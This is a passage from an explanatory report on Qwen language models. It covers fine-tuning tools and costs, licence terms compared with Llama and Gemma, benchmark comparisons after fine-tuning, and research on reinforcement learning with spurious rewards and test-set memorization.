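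Models like 35B-A3B need more memory than their speed suggests. All 35 billion parameters have to be in memory, so the four-bit weights take 17.5 gigabytes, compared with 4.5 for a conventional 9B model. Willison (2026) noted in *Qwen3.5* that the files for Qwen3.5-397B-A17B come to 807 gigabytes. Full fine-tuning of that model by the method above would take more than six terabytes of memory.

### Free tools

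A beginner doesn't need to write any of this training code. Unsloth, whose repackaged models appeared in the derivative counts, provides a free notebook for Qwen3.8-27B on Kaggle, a Google site that offers 30 free hours of GPU time. The user supplies the examples and runs the cells in order. The sample code in the guide uses rank 16 and stops after 100 steps of four examples each, so anyone who keeps those settings trains on about 400 examples. That is enough to learn how the tool works and perhaps to change a model's tone. Some of the adapters on Hugging Face with no downloads probably came from exercises like this.

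Several other tools use Qwen in their first examples. The quick-start code for TRL, Hugging Face's own training library, loads Qwen2.5-0.5B, and the equivalent code for Swift, a tool from Alibaba's ModelScope community, fine-tunes Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. In its notes for Qwen3.5, Alibaba directs developers to Swift, Unsloth and Llama-Factory, which is named after Llama, the model family that used to be the default. Qwen still isn't the default everywhere. Unsloth's link for reinforcement learning opens a notebook for a different model, Muse Glimmer 30B, with an instruction to change the name to Qwen3.8.

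The default model in a tutorial matters because many people never change it. Choosing Qwen as the default also partly reflects its existing popularity, since a library's maintainers need an example that is tiny, works reliably and has no licence form to fill in. So the tutorials probably reinforced Qwen's lead more than they caused it.

Some developers now leave the whole job of fine-tuning to an AI agent. On the page for Qwen4-35B-A3B, Qwen's newest open model, Hugging Face displays ready-made instructions to paste into a coding agent. One set is for fine-tuning the model and uploading the result to a new repository, and another is for doing the same with a four-bit copy. Each use adds one to the number of derivatives. Hugging Face probably generates these instructions for other companies' models too.

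*The model that didn't exist, so you made it yourself* (Sharma and Abid, 2026) describes making a smaller version of a 9B Qwen model that rewrites requests for an image generator. An agent used the 9B model to label 8,797 example requests, trained a 0.8B model on them and published it. The computing cost $16 in total, little enough that someone can try an idea just to see whether it works. The small model runs without a graphics card and returns valid output 99.7 per cent of the time, though a validly formatted prompt can still be dull.

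### What the licences allow

Apache 2.0 is a standard software licence, much older than any of these models. It lets anyone use, change and sell the work, and it includes a licence to the contributors' relevant patents. Anyone who passes on a changed version must include the licence, keep the existing notices and mark the files they changed, but may put their own terms on the changes. Meta and Google wrote their own licences instead, and Alibaba did the same for two of the Qwen2.5 models.

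| Licence | Models | Who can sell products based on them | Main conditions for a derivative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apache 2.0 | Most of Qwen2.5, all of the original Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 releases | Anyone | Keep notices and mark changes |
| Qwen | Qwen2.5-72B | Anyone with up to 100 million monthly users; larger companies must ask | Display "Built with Qwen" or "Improved using Qwen" |
| Qwen Research | Qwen2.5-3B | Nobody without a separate agreement | Non-commercial use only |
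| Llama Community | Llama 3.1 to Llama 4 | Most companies; those with over 700 million monthly users at release must ask | Begin the name with "Llama", display "Built with Llama", follow Meta's use policy |
| Gemma Terms of Use | Gemma 1 to Gemma 3 | Anyone | Pass Google's use restrictions on to every recipient |

The limits on user numbers affect only a handful of companies, but the other conditions are more of a nuisance for small developers. Someone who fine-tunes Llama-3.2-3B on tax law has to start the model's name with "Llama", and Meta's rule also covers models trained on Llama's outputs. Not everyone complies, and DeepSeek named one of its models DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. Gemma's terms similarly treat a model trained on Gemma's outputs to behave like Gemma as a derivative, and Google reserved the right to restrict uses that break its rules.

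More seriously, since Llama 3.2 Meta has withheld the licence for its multimodal models from people who live in the European Union and companies based there. The text-only Llama 3.2 models were unaffected, but both Llama 4 models are multimodal. A company in Berlin could therefore use a product built on Llama 4 but could not fine-tune the model. Qwen3, released the same month as Llama 4, had no such exclusion.

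Apache 2.0 allowed Empero to modify and publish the weights, but it grants no right to use the licensor's trademarks except to describe where the work came from. "Based on Qwen3.5-9B" is fine under that exception, but Empero's original title, "Qwen3.8-9B", is harder to defend.

The licence can't be the main reason for Qwen's lead, because Llama was the most popular parent for much of 2024 under stricter terms, and many hobbyists never read a licence. It probably matters more to companies, whose lawyers do. The four Qwen models that DeepSeek distilled in January 2025 all had sizes that Alibaba offers under Apache 2.0. DeepSeek did not use the 3B or the 72B, which have other licences, and based its largest distilled model on a 70B Llama instead. It may have preferred Llama at that size, but the choice is consistent with wanting to release small models for commercial use with as few complications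 as possible.

Google released Gemma 4 under Apache 2.0 in April 2026, so developers choosing between new small models from Alibaba and Google no longer have a licensing reason to prefer Qwen.

### Closed flagships and possible restrictions

Alibaba never opened all of its Qwen models. It sold access to Qwen2.5-Turbo and Qwen2.5-Plus alongside the open Qwen2.5 models, and did not release the weights of Qwen3-Max. It sold Qwen3.5-Plus as a hosted version with built-in tools and a longer context, but also published a 397B model. It released the weights of the largest Qwen3.8 in full, all 2.4 trillion parameters. The closed Qwen4-Max of 16 November 2026 returns to the earlier practice, and the three months of an open flagship may turn out to have been the exception.

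Few people could have fine-tuned Qwen4-Max even with its weights, since 2.4 trillion of them would take up 4.8 terabytes at 16 bits each. The lack of weights matters more to developers who want to use the model as a teacher for other models. If Alibaba's terms allow it, they can still train on answers bought from Qwen4-Max, which cost $4.50 per million output tokens according to Stan. DeepSeek used 4.3 billion tokens for its distilled models, and that much text would cost about $19,000 at this price, not counting rejected attempts. Bought answers are enough for the first phase of the Qwen3 recipe. The second phase needs the teacher's probabilities for the student's own answers, which are easy to get only with the weights, so outside developers will have to use a smaller Qwen4 model or an older flagship as the teacher.

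Licence terms for mid-sized models have also been less predictable. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which Alibaba released in August 2026 to preview the Qwen4 design, has 125 billion parameters and uses six billion per token. *Qwen4's architecture is here early, firing 6B parameters out of 125B* (Constantin, 2026) reported that its licence may not qualify for the open-source exemption in the EU's AI Act. That exemption spares developers of general-purpose models some of the Act's paperwork if their licence allows people to use, modify and distribute the model freely. Apache 2.0 allows this, so Flash-Next presumably has stricter terms.

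On 4 December Alibaba released Qwen4-35B-A3B under Apache 2.0. TechNode lists support for popular programs that run models locally, such as llama.cpp and Ollama. 凤凰网's *阿里正式开源Qwen4-35B-A3B* (2026) reports that, by Alibaba's own scores, the model beat Qwen3.8-Flash, a sibling of the larger Flash-Next, on several tests of programming and medical reasoning.

The download is larger than the name suggests. Hugging Face counts 57 billion parameters in the repository. The extra 22 billion or so are mostly lookup tables for short sequences of tokens, and the model reads values from them instead of calculating with them. At 16 bits, the full set takes about 114 gigabytes instead of 70. Constantin describes a similar table in Flash-Next that the software can move out of the accelerator's main memory. Doing the same with the new model's tables would explain how a quantized copy can run on a 24-gigabyte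 card.

Two further changes would matter more to people who build on Qwen, but the evidence for both is thin. In August 2026 TNW reported, without giving details, that Alibaba wanted to charge the heaviest users of its open models and that the Chinese government was considering limits on overseas access to the country's best models.

Alibaba can't charge for models it has already released under Apache 2.0, because that licence is perpetual and free as long as users keep to its terms. To charge for new models, it would have to release them under a different licence, perhaps with a user limit like the one for Qwen2.5-72B, or keep them closed. Hosting companies and large businesses would pay a fee aimed at the heaviest users, but most people who upload derivatives would not.

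Export limits could do more harm, depending on which models they covered. A rule that applied only to the most capable models might not affect a 4B or 35B model. Even after a complete ban, the existing weights would remain on Hugging Face, an American site, and on thousands of private machines. Developers would keep fine-tuning them, just as many still use Qwen2.5 two years after its release. But they would no longer get a better model with each new generation, and new projects could use Gemma instead, which now has the same licence.

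## How small Qwen models compare with rivals after fine-tuning

When developers fine-tune several small models on the same data, a Qwen model usually scores at or near the top. But at around four billion parameters, it often leads the closest Llama or Gemma model by a point or less, and in some tests a rival scores higher. These results are a reasonable basis for choosing Qwen, but hardly enough to explain why it has almost five times as many derivatives as Llama.

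### Distil Labs' ranking

The most favourable result for Qwen comes from Distil Labs, a company that sells fine-tuning. It fine-tuned 12 small models on eight tasks, and the top-ranked model was Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a July 2025 update of Qwen3-4B. Llama models improved the most. The company has an interest in showing that small fine-tuned models can replace large ones, but no obvious reason to prefer Qwen to Llama.

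*Machine Learning Without Data*, a workshop paper from the company by Golebiowski, Gryka and colleagues, describes the company's method. The customer describes the task and supplies 10 to 50 examples. A large teacher model writes about 10,000 more, and rules discard any that are malformed, off-topic or nearly identical to earlier ones. The small model then trains on the rest with a LoRA adapter. The teacher for Qwen was OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which was given the same tests with a few worked examples in its prompt. The last column below comes from a parallel experiment, in which a 70-billion-parameter Llama was the teacher for Llama-3.2-3B.

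| Task | Teacher of Qwen | Qwen3-4B before | Qwen3-4B after | Llama-3.2-3B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC (classification) | 89 | 51 | 93 | 92 |
| Banking77 (classification) | 92 | 87 | 89 | 89.5 |
| Ecommerce (classification) | 88 | 75 | 90 | 91 |
| Mental Health (classification) | 81 | 78 | 82 | 85 |
| Docs (extracting information) | 82 | 64 | 84 | not tested |
| HotpotQA (questions with documents) | 93 | 88 | 93 | 95 |
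| Roman Empire QA (questions with documents) | 75 | 65 | 80 | 99 |
| SQuAD 2.0 (questions without documents) | 52 | 26 | 71 | 64 |

Qwen3-4B matched or beat its teacher on seven of the eight tasks, mostly by small margins. The exception was SQuAD 2.0, where it won by 19 points. Both models had to answer that test from memory, and Qwen3-4B had just trained on questions drawn from the relevant documents. Without SQuAD, its average lead falls from 3.8 points to 1.6, which is still impressive for a model with a thirtieth of its teacher's parameters.

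The table is much weaker evidence that Qwen is a better base for fine-tuning than Llama. Llama-3.2-3B scored higher than the Qwen model on five of their seven shared tasks, even though it is smaller. The experiments used different teacher models, so this is not a controlled comparison, and the Roman Empire scores look especially doubtful because the two models were already 26 points apart before training. Without that task, Qwen averages 86.3 and Llama averages 86.1.

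### Thirteen models on customer support

*Can One Adapted Model Do It All?* (Laskar, Fu and Bhushan TN, 2026) reports a larger and better controlled comparison, run at Dialpad, a business phone company. It covered eight customer-support tasks, such as summarizing a meeting or identifying why someone had called. Four tasks used public data and four used Dialpad's own records, together providing about 74,000 training examples and 8,600 test examples. The researchers fully fine-tuned a separate copy of each parent model for every task.

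They scored the classification tasks by the share of exactly right labels and the others by ROUGE-1, which measures how many words an answer has in common with a reference answer. These are the averages over all eight tasks:

| Parent | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 53.0 | 64.9 | 11.9 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 45.7 | 63.9 | 18.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 48.1 | 63.9 | 15.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 51.7 | 63.8 | 12.1 |
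| Llama-3.1-8B | 45.4 | 63.6 | 18.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 45.2 | 63.4 | 18.2 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 50.4 | 63.1 | 12.7 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 46.7 | 62.6 | 15.9 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 40.6 | 62.3 | 21.7 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 37.7 | 60.6 | 22.9 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 42.5 | 60.0 | 17.5 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 32.2 | 59.9 | 27.7 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 25.7 | 56.7 | 31.0 |

After fine-tuning, Qwen3-4B, Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B score within a point of each other. Qwen3-4B has the advantage of being half the size of Llama-3.1-8B, but it is about the same size as Gemma-3-4B. Differences of under a point are weak evidence that one model is better, because the results have no error margins and Qwen3.5-4B scored higher than the larger Qwen3.5-9B. Gemma did well at the smallest sizes. On Dialpad's own four tasks, Gemma-3-1B averaged 64.6 and the larger Qwen3-1.7B averaged 64.5.

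Fine-tuning also made model size matter much less, cutting Qwen3-32B's lead over Qwen3-0.6B from 27 points to eight. After fine-tuning, Qwen3-4B was only 1.5 points behind Qwen3-32B, a model eight times its size.

Fine-tuning lowered most Qwen models' scores on one task, answering questions about a product. Laskar and colleagues had only 200 training examples for it, which a program had simulated, whereas experts had written the test. Qwen3-4B's score fell from 47.5 to 37.3, and every other Qwen model in the detailed results except the 0.6B also scored lower. With an adapter instead of full fine-tuning, Qwen3-4B's score fell only to 44.7, presumably because the adapter changed the model less.

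Training on tasks one after another instead of all together affected accuracy far more than the choice of base model did. When Laskar and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on four tasks in sequence, its accuracy on the first, recognizing customers' intentions, dropped to 25.9 per cent. A model trained only on that task reached 99.5 per cent, and one trained on all four together reached 97.7. Models fine-tuned on a single task also do badly on other tasks, and merging helped with this. Averaging the weights of each single-task Qwen3-4B model with those of its base model raised its scores on the other public tasks by nearly 15 points, without lowering scores on its own task on average.

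The ranking would probably be similar with adapters. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that LoRA keeps a median of 98 per cent of the gain from full fine-tuning, with little difference between Qwen3 and small Llama models. In one exception, a Dialpad task with 30 possible labels, Qwen3-1.7B scored 76.2 with full fine-tuning but 42.2 with an adapter.

### Narrower tests, and some that Qwen lost

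Mastercard used a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B to interpret the cramped text on card statements, and wanted a smaller model. In *How Small Can You Go?*, Huang, Drietomský and colleagues (2026) trained eight models on 6,125 records to split each line into fields such as the merchant's name, street and phone number, then tested them on 1,213 records. They scored the models by F1, which combines the share of extracted fields that are correct with the share of real fields that the model finds. The best scores were 96.75 for a new fine-tune of Llama-3.1-8B, 96.60 for Qwen3.5-4B and 96.24 for Gemma 3 4B.

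Qwen lost narrowly on F1, but it got all ten fields right in 1,112 records, compared with 1,110 for Llama and 1,092 for Gemma. It was also 1.2 times as fast as Llama. All these scores are slightly inflated, because Huang and colleagues saved 12 versions of each model during training and reported the one that did best on the test itself. Qwen's main attraction for Mastercard would be that it needs half the memory.

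Conversation is harder to score, and which model comes first depends on the scoring method. In *Can Small Language Models Handle Context-Summarized Multi-Turn Customer-Service QA?*, Cooray, Sumanathilaka and Raju (2026) fine-tuned nine models on about 128,000 examples from simulated conversations with a bank. On a test set of 36,669 examples, Qwen3-4B came first on three of five measures of similarity to the reference answers. But when three people rated 500 answers from each of the models with three to four billion parameters, Llama-3.2-3B averaged 4.15 out of 5, Qwen3-4B 4.07 and Microsoft's Phi-4-mini 4.06.

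The human ratings deserve more weight than the similarity scores. On ROUGE-L, one of the similarity measures that Qwen led, it scored 0.40 against 0.30 for OpenAI's much larger GPT-4.1, but the raters clearly preferred GPT-4.1 and gave it 4.63. Fine-tuning had taught the small models to phrase things like the reference answers, which raises their similarity scores.

Gemma 3 4B did very badly in this test, with a score of 2.69 from the human raters. Since it was close to Qwen at both Dialpad and Mastercard, something about the set-up probably didn't suit it. Cooray and colleagues trained every model with the same learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment, and it was a fifth of Mastercard's. They also discouraged repeated words when generating answers with Gemma, but not with the other models. Anyone who saw only this test would greatly overestimate Qwen's advantage over Gemma.

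In *Democratizing AI with Small Language Models*, Cersosimo (2026) gave nine untuned models 1,085 multiple-choice questions. Qwen3.5-2B scored 64.98 per cent and IBM's Granite-3.3-2B scored 64.61 per cent. On 402 of the questions, exactly one of the two was right, Qwen 203 times and Granite 199 times. Two equally good models would differ by at least four questions about 88 per cent of the time, so the test doesn't show which is better.

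Cersosimo then fine-tuned some of the models and tested them on 108 questions. Qwen2.5-Coder-3B went from 71 correct answers to 100, Qwen2.5-1.5B from 76 to 97, and SmolLM2-1.7B, a small model from Hugging Face, from 50 to 78. The two Qwen models did clearly better than SmolLM2, but the three-question gap between them is too small to show which is better. The results for fine-tuned models don't include Llama, Gemma or Granite. All 1,085 questions come from 158 templates, so the test closely resembles the training data.

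Google's Gemma 4 is a more current rival, and two 2026 studies each fine-tune its E4B model and a 4B Qwen on the same data. *Learning from Mutants* covers loop invariants, which are statements that stay true each time a program repeats a step. *Internalizing Tool Knowledge in Small Language Models via QLoRA Fine-Tuning* covers the use of software tools. Because each study covers one narrow skill, neither can show which base model is better in general.

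The studies' designs also show how hard it is to compare the models fairly. Gemma-4-E4B has about eight billion parameters in total, although its name refers to roughly 4.5 billion "effective" ones. In the tool study, adapters of the same rank made up 1.62 per cent of Qwen3-4B's parameters but only 0.63 per cent of Gemma's. Identical settings can therefore change one model more than the other, which may cause a difference in the results.

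### Best after tuning or most improved

The model that improves most after fine-tuning is often one that started with a low score. At Dialpad, Qwen3-0.6B gained 31 points, more than any other model, but still finished last. In Cersosimo's test, SmolLM2-1.7B answered 28 more questions correctly after fine-tuning and Qwen2.5-Coder-3B answered 29 more, but their final scores were 22 questions apart. Distil Labs found that Llama models gained the most, and they may well have started with low scores too.

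The measured gain from fine-tuning can even depend on the wording of the prompt. Huang and colleagues tried two prompts on the untuned Qwen3.5-0.8B, which scored 2.5 with one and 27.1 with the other. After fine-tuning, it scored 94.6 with both, so the gain was about 25 points larger with the first prompt.

A developer who has decided to fine-tune should therefore compare models' scores after tuning, preferably on their own data, and pick the smallest model that is accurate enough. The gain from tuning helps in deciding whether to fine-tune at all. If a model does the job nearly as well with a good prompt, collecting training examples may not be worth the work.

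### A text-to-SQL example

Distil Labs' *Distil-Qwen3-4B-Text2SQL* is one of 489 fine-tunes that Hugging Face listed for Qwen3-4B. It translates English questions into SQL, the language used to query databases. The company started with 50 human-checked examples, used DeepSeek-V3 to expand them to about 10,000, and trained the model on the data in four passes.

| Measure | Qwen3-4B | Fine-tuned model | DeepSeek-V3 (teacher) |
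|---|---|---|---|
| Correct according to an AI judge | 62% | 80% | 80% |
| Identical to the reference query | 16% | 60% | 48% |
| ROUGE (text similarity) | 84.2% | 89.5% | 87.6% |
| METEOR (text similarity) | 87.3% | 86.1% | 85.1% |

Suppose a table lists employees and their salaries, and a user asks how many earn more than 50,000. The reference query might be:

`SELECT COUNT(*) FROM employees WHERE salary > 50000`

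A model could write `COUNT(id)` instead of `COUNT(*)`. If every employee has an id, the answer is the same, so a judge should accept the query even though it fails the exact-match test. Another model might write `>=` instead of `>`, which adds only one character but wrongly counts people who earn exactly 50,000.

The measures disagree partly because a correct query can be written differently from the reference. If the judge accepted every query identical to the reference, 46 per cent of the original model's answers were correct but written differently, compared with 20 per cent after fine-tuning. The model had learned to make fewer mistakes and to write queries in the expected style. METEOR, which gives credit for partial matches, ranks the original model first and the teacher last, the reverse of the order a user would care about, so its fall of 1.2 points after fine-tuning is no reason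 to worry.

The number of test questions matters more, but the model card doesn't give it. All the percentages in the first two rows are even, which would fit a test of 50 questions. In that case, the judged score rose from 31 correct answers to 40, which is encouraging but could be partly luck. The rise in identical queries, from 8 to 30, is far too big to be luck.

Even smaller models can learn this task to some extent. Oxen.ai, another company that promotes its own fine-tuning tools, reports in *How to Fine-Tune Qwen3 on Text2SQL to GPT-4o level performance* that fine-tuning raised Qwen3-0.6B's score from 8 to 42 per cent on the company's own test. A fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B scored 57 per cent, compared with 45 per cent for GPT-4o.

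### Where small models fall short

Small models have less to copy when they write jokes. In serendip-ml's *Fine-tuned 3B Beats Haiku on Agent Task*, each of seven sizes of Qwen2.5 had to write 1,000 different jokes, which Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 rated from one to five stars. The models first trained on 3,000 of the better jokes Haiku had written. They then trained on 300 pairs of jokes by the fine-tuned models, learning to favour the one Haiku had rated higher.

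| Qwen2.5 size | Before | After both stages | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 1.18 | 1.48 | 0.30 |
| 1.5B | 1.49 | 2.44 | 0.95 |
| 3B | 1.55 | 2.70 | 1.15 |
| 7B | 1.70 | 2.84 | 1.14 |
| 14B | 1.81 | 3.07 | 1.26 |
| 32B | 1.90 | 3.04 | 1.14 |
| 72B | 2.21 | 3.10 | 0.89 |

Haiku's own jokes averaged 2.62, so the 3B model scored slightly higher. serendip-ml argues that using Haiku as the judge gives Haiku an advantage. But the small models had learned first from jokes that Haiku had rated three or four stars, and then from its ratings of their own jokes, so they had a good chance to learn which jokes it rates highly. People might rate the jokes quite differently.

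The 0.5B model gained least from fine-tuning, whereas at Dialpad the smallest model gained most. Apparently, a very small model can learn to pick the right label from a list, but a few thousand examples don't teach it the abilities it needs to handle a thousand different jokes. Increasing model size beyond 14B brought almost no further improvement, which serendip-ml attributes to the small training set.

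Fine-tuning can also make a very small model worse at the task it is trained on. In one experiment in *Where Should LoRA Go?* (2026), Qwen3.5-0.8B was fine-tuned on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and its score on them fell from 29.7 to 14.8 per cent. The adapter covered only one type of component in the model. The model's general knowledge score barely changed.

Long reasoning is a particular problem for small models. In *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, Li, Yue and colleagues (2025) prepared two sets of solutions to 7,500 mathematics problems, one with long, exploratory reasoning and one with short, direct steps. They fine-tuned each model on each set and averaged its scores on five mathematics tests.

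| Parent | After long solutions | After short solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 14.8 | 19.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 27.0 | 34.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 40.3 | 43.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.9 | 47.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 59.2 | 54.3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 73.0 | 59.3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 15.8 | 19.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 32.5 | 33.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 35.2 | 31.5 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 58.2 | 54.3 |

In both the Qwen and Llama families, models with three billion parameters or fewer did better with short solutions, and those with seven billion or more did better with long ones. The Qwen models scored well above Llama models of similar size in most comparisons, so Qwen's advantage seems to be larger in mathematics than in customer support.

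These results seem to conflict with the success of DeepSeek's distilled 1.5B model, which trained on very long solutions. The amount of data probably explains much of the difference. According to *Through the Valley* (2025), small models get worse after 8,000 long examples and then recover as they train on more. Gemma 3 1B fell to about a quarter of its original accuracy. Qwen2.5-14B was well above its original accuracy after 16,000 examples, while Qwen2.5-1.5B needed 32,000 to slightly exceed its own. DeepSeek used 800,000. It also started from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, and Li, Yue and colleagues found that models already specialized in mathematics have less trouble with long solutions.

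A developer with only a few thousand examples can mix long and short solutions. Fine-tuned on one long solution for every four short ones, Qwen2.5-3B averaged 45.9, compared with 43.4 on short solutions alone and 40.3 on long solutions alone.

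## What reinforcement learning experiments on Qwen show

Small Qwen models often improve faster under reinforcement learning than Llama models of the same size. Some of that advantage comes from useful habits, such as checking intermediate results. But one Qwen model gained 21 points on a standard mathematics test when researchers gave it random rewards, and it could reproduce the endings of more than half of that test's problems. An improvement shown only on Qwen models is therefore weak evidence that a training method works.

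### How a model learns from checked answers

In reinforcement learning with checkable answers, the developer supplies only the problems and their correct results, and the model attempts each problem several times. The attempts differ because the software picks each token at random according to the model's probabilities. A program compares each final result with the correct one and gives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The training algorithm then makes the tokens in the better attempts more likely and those in the worse attempts less likely.

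DeepSeek trained R1 with a version of this called GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which judges each attempt against the other attempts at the same problem. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, write the resulting score, called the advantage, as

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

Here rᵢ is the reward for attempt i, and the mean and standard deviation are calculated over the whole group. Suppose the model answers a problem four times and gets it right once. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.433. The right answer has an advantage of 0.75/0.433, or 1.73, and each wrong answer has an advantage of −0.25/0.433, or −0.58. If three of the four answers had been right, each right answer would have had an advantage of only 0.58. The algorithm therefore reinforces right answers most strongly when they are rare.

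If all four answers are right, or all four are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from that problem. This kind of reinforcement learning can only build on problems the parent already solves some of the time, so the choice of parent matters.

### Why so many experiments used Qwen

After DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, many research groups wanted to try its training method on models they could afford to train. Qwen2.5 came in small sizes, was already good at mathematics and gave results quickly. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that test scores rose substantially within 50 training steps in its experiments on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The paper describes Qwen as the default choice for open research on this kind of training, and cites ten recent papers whose conclusions were based mainly on Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

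A model that improves this easily is convenient for a group with a small budget, but it may improve for reasons unrelated to the method being tested.

### The number game

One experiment on why Qwen improves so readily uses Countdown, a game in which the player combines a few numbers to reach a target. For example, the player can use 25, 30, 3 and 4 to reach 32 with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. The game requires little mathematical knowledge, so it mostly tests the ability to search for a solution.

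In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (2025), Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B on the number game Countdown for 250 steps, with four attempts per problem. They used PPO, an older algorithm related to GRPO. Both models started with similarly low scores. Around step 30, Qwen began to write much longer answers and solve more of the problems. It finished at about 60 per cent and Llama at about 30.

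Gandhi and colleagues looked for four habits in the models' answers:

- checking a result
- abandoning an approach that isn't working
- setting an intermediate goal
- working backwards from the target

Before any reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-3B showed all four behaviors more often than both Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.1-70B, a model over 20 times its size.

To test whether the habits caused the improvement, they first fine-tuned Llama on Countdown solutions that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written to show those habits. After the same reinforcement learning, it matched or beat Qwen. It did equally well when the solutions showed the habits but were all wrong. When the solutions had no reasoning, or only placeholder text of the same length, Llama stayed at about 30 to 35 per cent. Neither the correctness nor the length of the solutions can therefore explain the improvement.

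Those examples all came from the game, so Gandhi and colleagues also tried more general text. They selected mathematical web pages that displayed the habits, had Qwen2.5-32B rewrite them as questions, thoughts and answers, and trained Llama on 8.3 million tokens of the result. This Llama matched Qwen after reinforcement learning on Countdown. A second Llama, trained on pages without the habits, improved little. Qwen2.5-32B had rewritten those pages too, so imitating Qwen's style can't explain the difference.

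This is good evidence that habits matter, because the researchers changed them and observed the effect. But the experiments covered only one game and two small models, and other tasks may depend on other habits. It is encouraging for developers that Llama's disadvantage was easy to fix.

### Gains from random rewards

Shao and colleagues asked how much of Qwen's improvement depends on correct rewards. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO five times on the same problems, changing only the rule for giving a reward. Before training, the model scored 49.4 per cent on MATH-500, the set of 500 mathematics problems that DeepSeek also used.

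| Reward | Which answers receive it | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Those with the right result | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | Those that match the untrained model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| Incorrect | Those that match a particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Random | Each answer, with a probability of one half | 21.4 |
| Format | Those that put something in the box for the final result | 13.8 |

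The most surprising result is that random rewards produced nearly three-quarters of the gain from correct ones. In the example with four attempts, a coin toss is as likely to count against the right answer as in its favour, so the right answer's advantage averages zero.

Shao and colleagues repeated the training with the same rewards on eight more models, including four Llamas and two versions of OLMo 2, a model from Ai2 with public training data. The Llama and OLMo models mostly stayed the same or got worse with random, incorrect or format rewards. The effect also varied within the Qwen family. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B took over 100 steps to gain from random rewards, and the paper reports clear gains for the general-purpose Qwen2.5 models only with the other rewards.

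The results also depended on the age of the test. On AIME 2024, random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 10.2 points, compared with 15.3 for correct rewards. On AIME 2025, whose problems are newer than the model, correct rewards had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed the score by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

Shao and colleagues also tried two published training methods, one that uses majority votes on the test problems and one that trains on a single example. Both consistently improved Qwen models but, with few exceptions, failed to improve other model families. A group that tested only Qwen could not have noticed this difference.

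### A habit of writing Python

Shao and colleagues suspected that random rewards were reinforcing something the model already did. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65 per cent of its MATH-500 answers. It had no way to run the code, so it also made up the output, often accurately. It got 60.9 per cent of those answers right, but only 28.0 per cent of the ones without code. (A table in the paper gives 35.0 for the latter, but only 28.0 is consistent with the overall score of 49.4.)

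After the model was trained with random rewards, over 95 per cent of its answers contained Python. On average across the different rewards, 58 per cent of the model's improvement came from problems where it had switched from plain language to code.

Making Qwen2.5-Math-7B begin each answer with "Let's solve this using Python" had much of the same effect, raising its score by 15 points without any training. The same sentence lowered the score of the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B by 19 points and that of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by 22. Those models are worse at mathematics when they use code, so reinforcing their use of Python would not help them.

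Qwen's habit of writing Python doesn't fully explain the gains. When Shao and colleagues withheld rewards from any answer containing Python, the format reward stopped helping Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but the incorrect reward worked as well as before on MATH-500. They suggest that training may also encourage other useful behaviors, such as less repetition.

### How much a different prompt achieves

The 49.4 per cent starting score was misleadingly low. Alibaba's chat template wraps each question in standard text that marks the user's turn and the model's. Qwen2.5-Math-7B is a base model, so it had not been trained with this template. In *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the model scored 50.6 per cent on MATH-500 with the template and 72.2 per cent without it.

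| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH-500 (per cent) |
|---|---|
| With the official prompt, before training | 49.4 |
| With an opening sentence about Python, before training | 64.4 |
| Without the template, before training | 72.2 |
| After training with random rewards | 70.8 |
| After training with correct rewards | 78.5 |

Removing the template raised the score by about as much as training on random rewards. The scores come from two research groups, but their starting scores with the template are only about a point apart, so the comparison is reasonable. Training on random rewards seems mostly to have adapted the model to an unsuitable prompt. Training on correct rewards raised the score to about six points above the model's score without the template.

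Shao and colleagues found that adding irrelevant placeholder text to the prompt raised the untrained model's score. Their follow-up post, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, reports an improvement of 19.4 per cent (presumably percentage points) over Qwen's default prompt. A 20-point gain reported on this model may therefore reflect little more than a poor choice of starting prompt.

### Memorized test problems

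Better prompts and habits might help Qwen either use real mathematical skill or recall answers. MATH-500 is older than Qwen2.5, and copies of its problems and solutions are on the public web. The test is contaminated if Qwen's training data included them.

Wu and colleagues tested models by giving them the first part of each problem and asking for the rest. One problem begins "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". Qwen2.5-7B completed the original question exactly, including the part about perfect powers and the number 2²⁴, and then answered it correctly. Llama-3.1-8B made up a different question.

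The next table shows how often each model, given the first 60 per cent of a problem, reproduced the rest word for word. The table uses the May 2025 version of LiveMathBench, a newer set of problems.

| Model | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveMathBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 54.6% | 20.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.2% | 13.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 21.8% | 16.7% | 0% | 0% |
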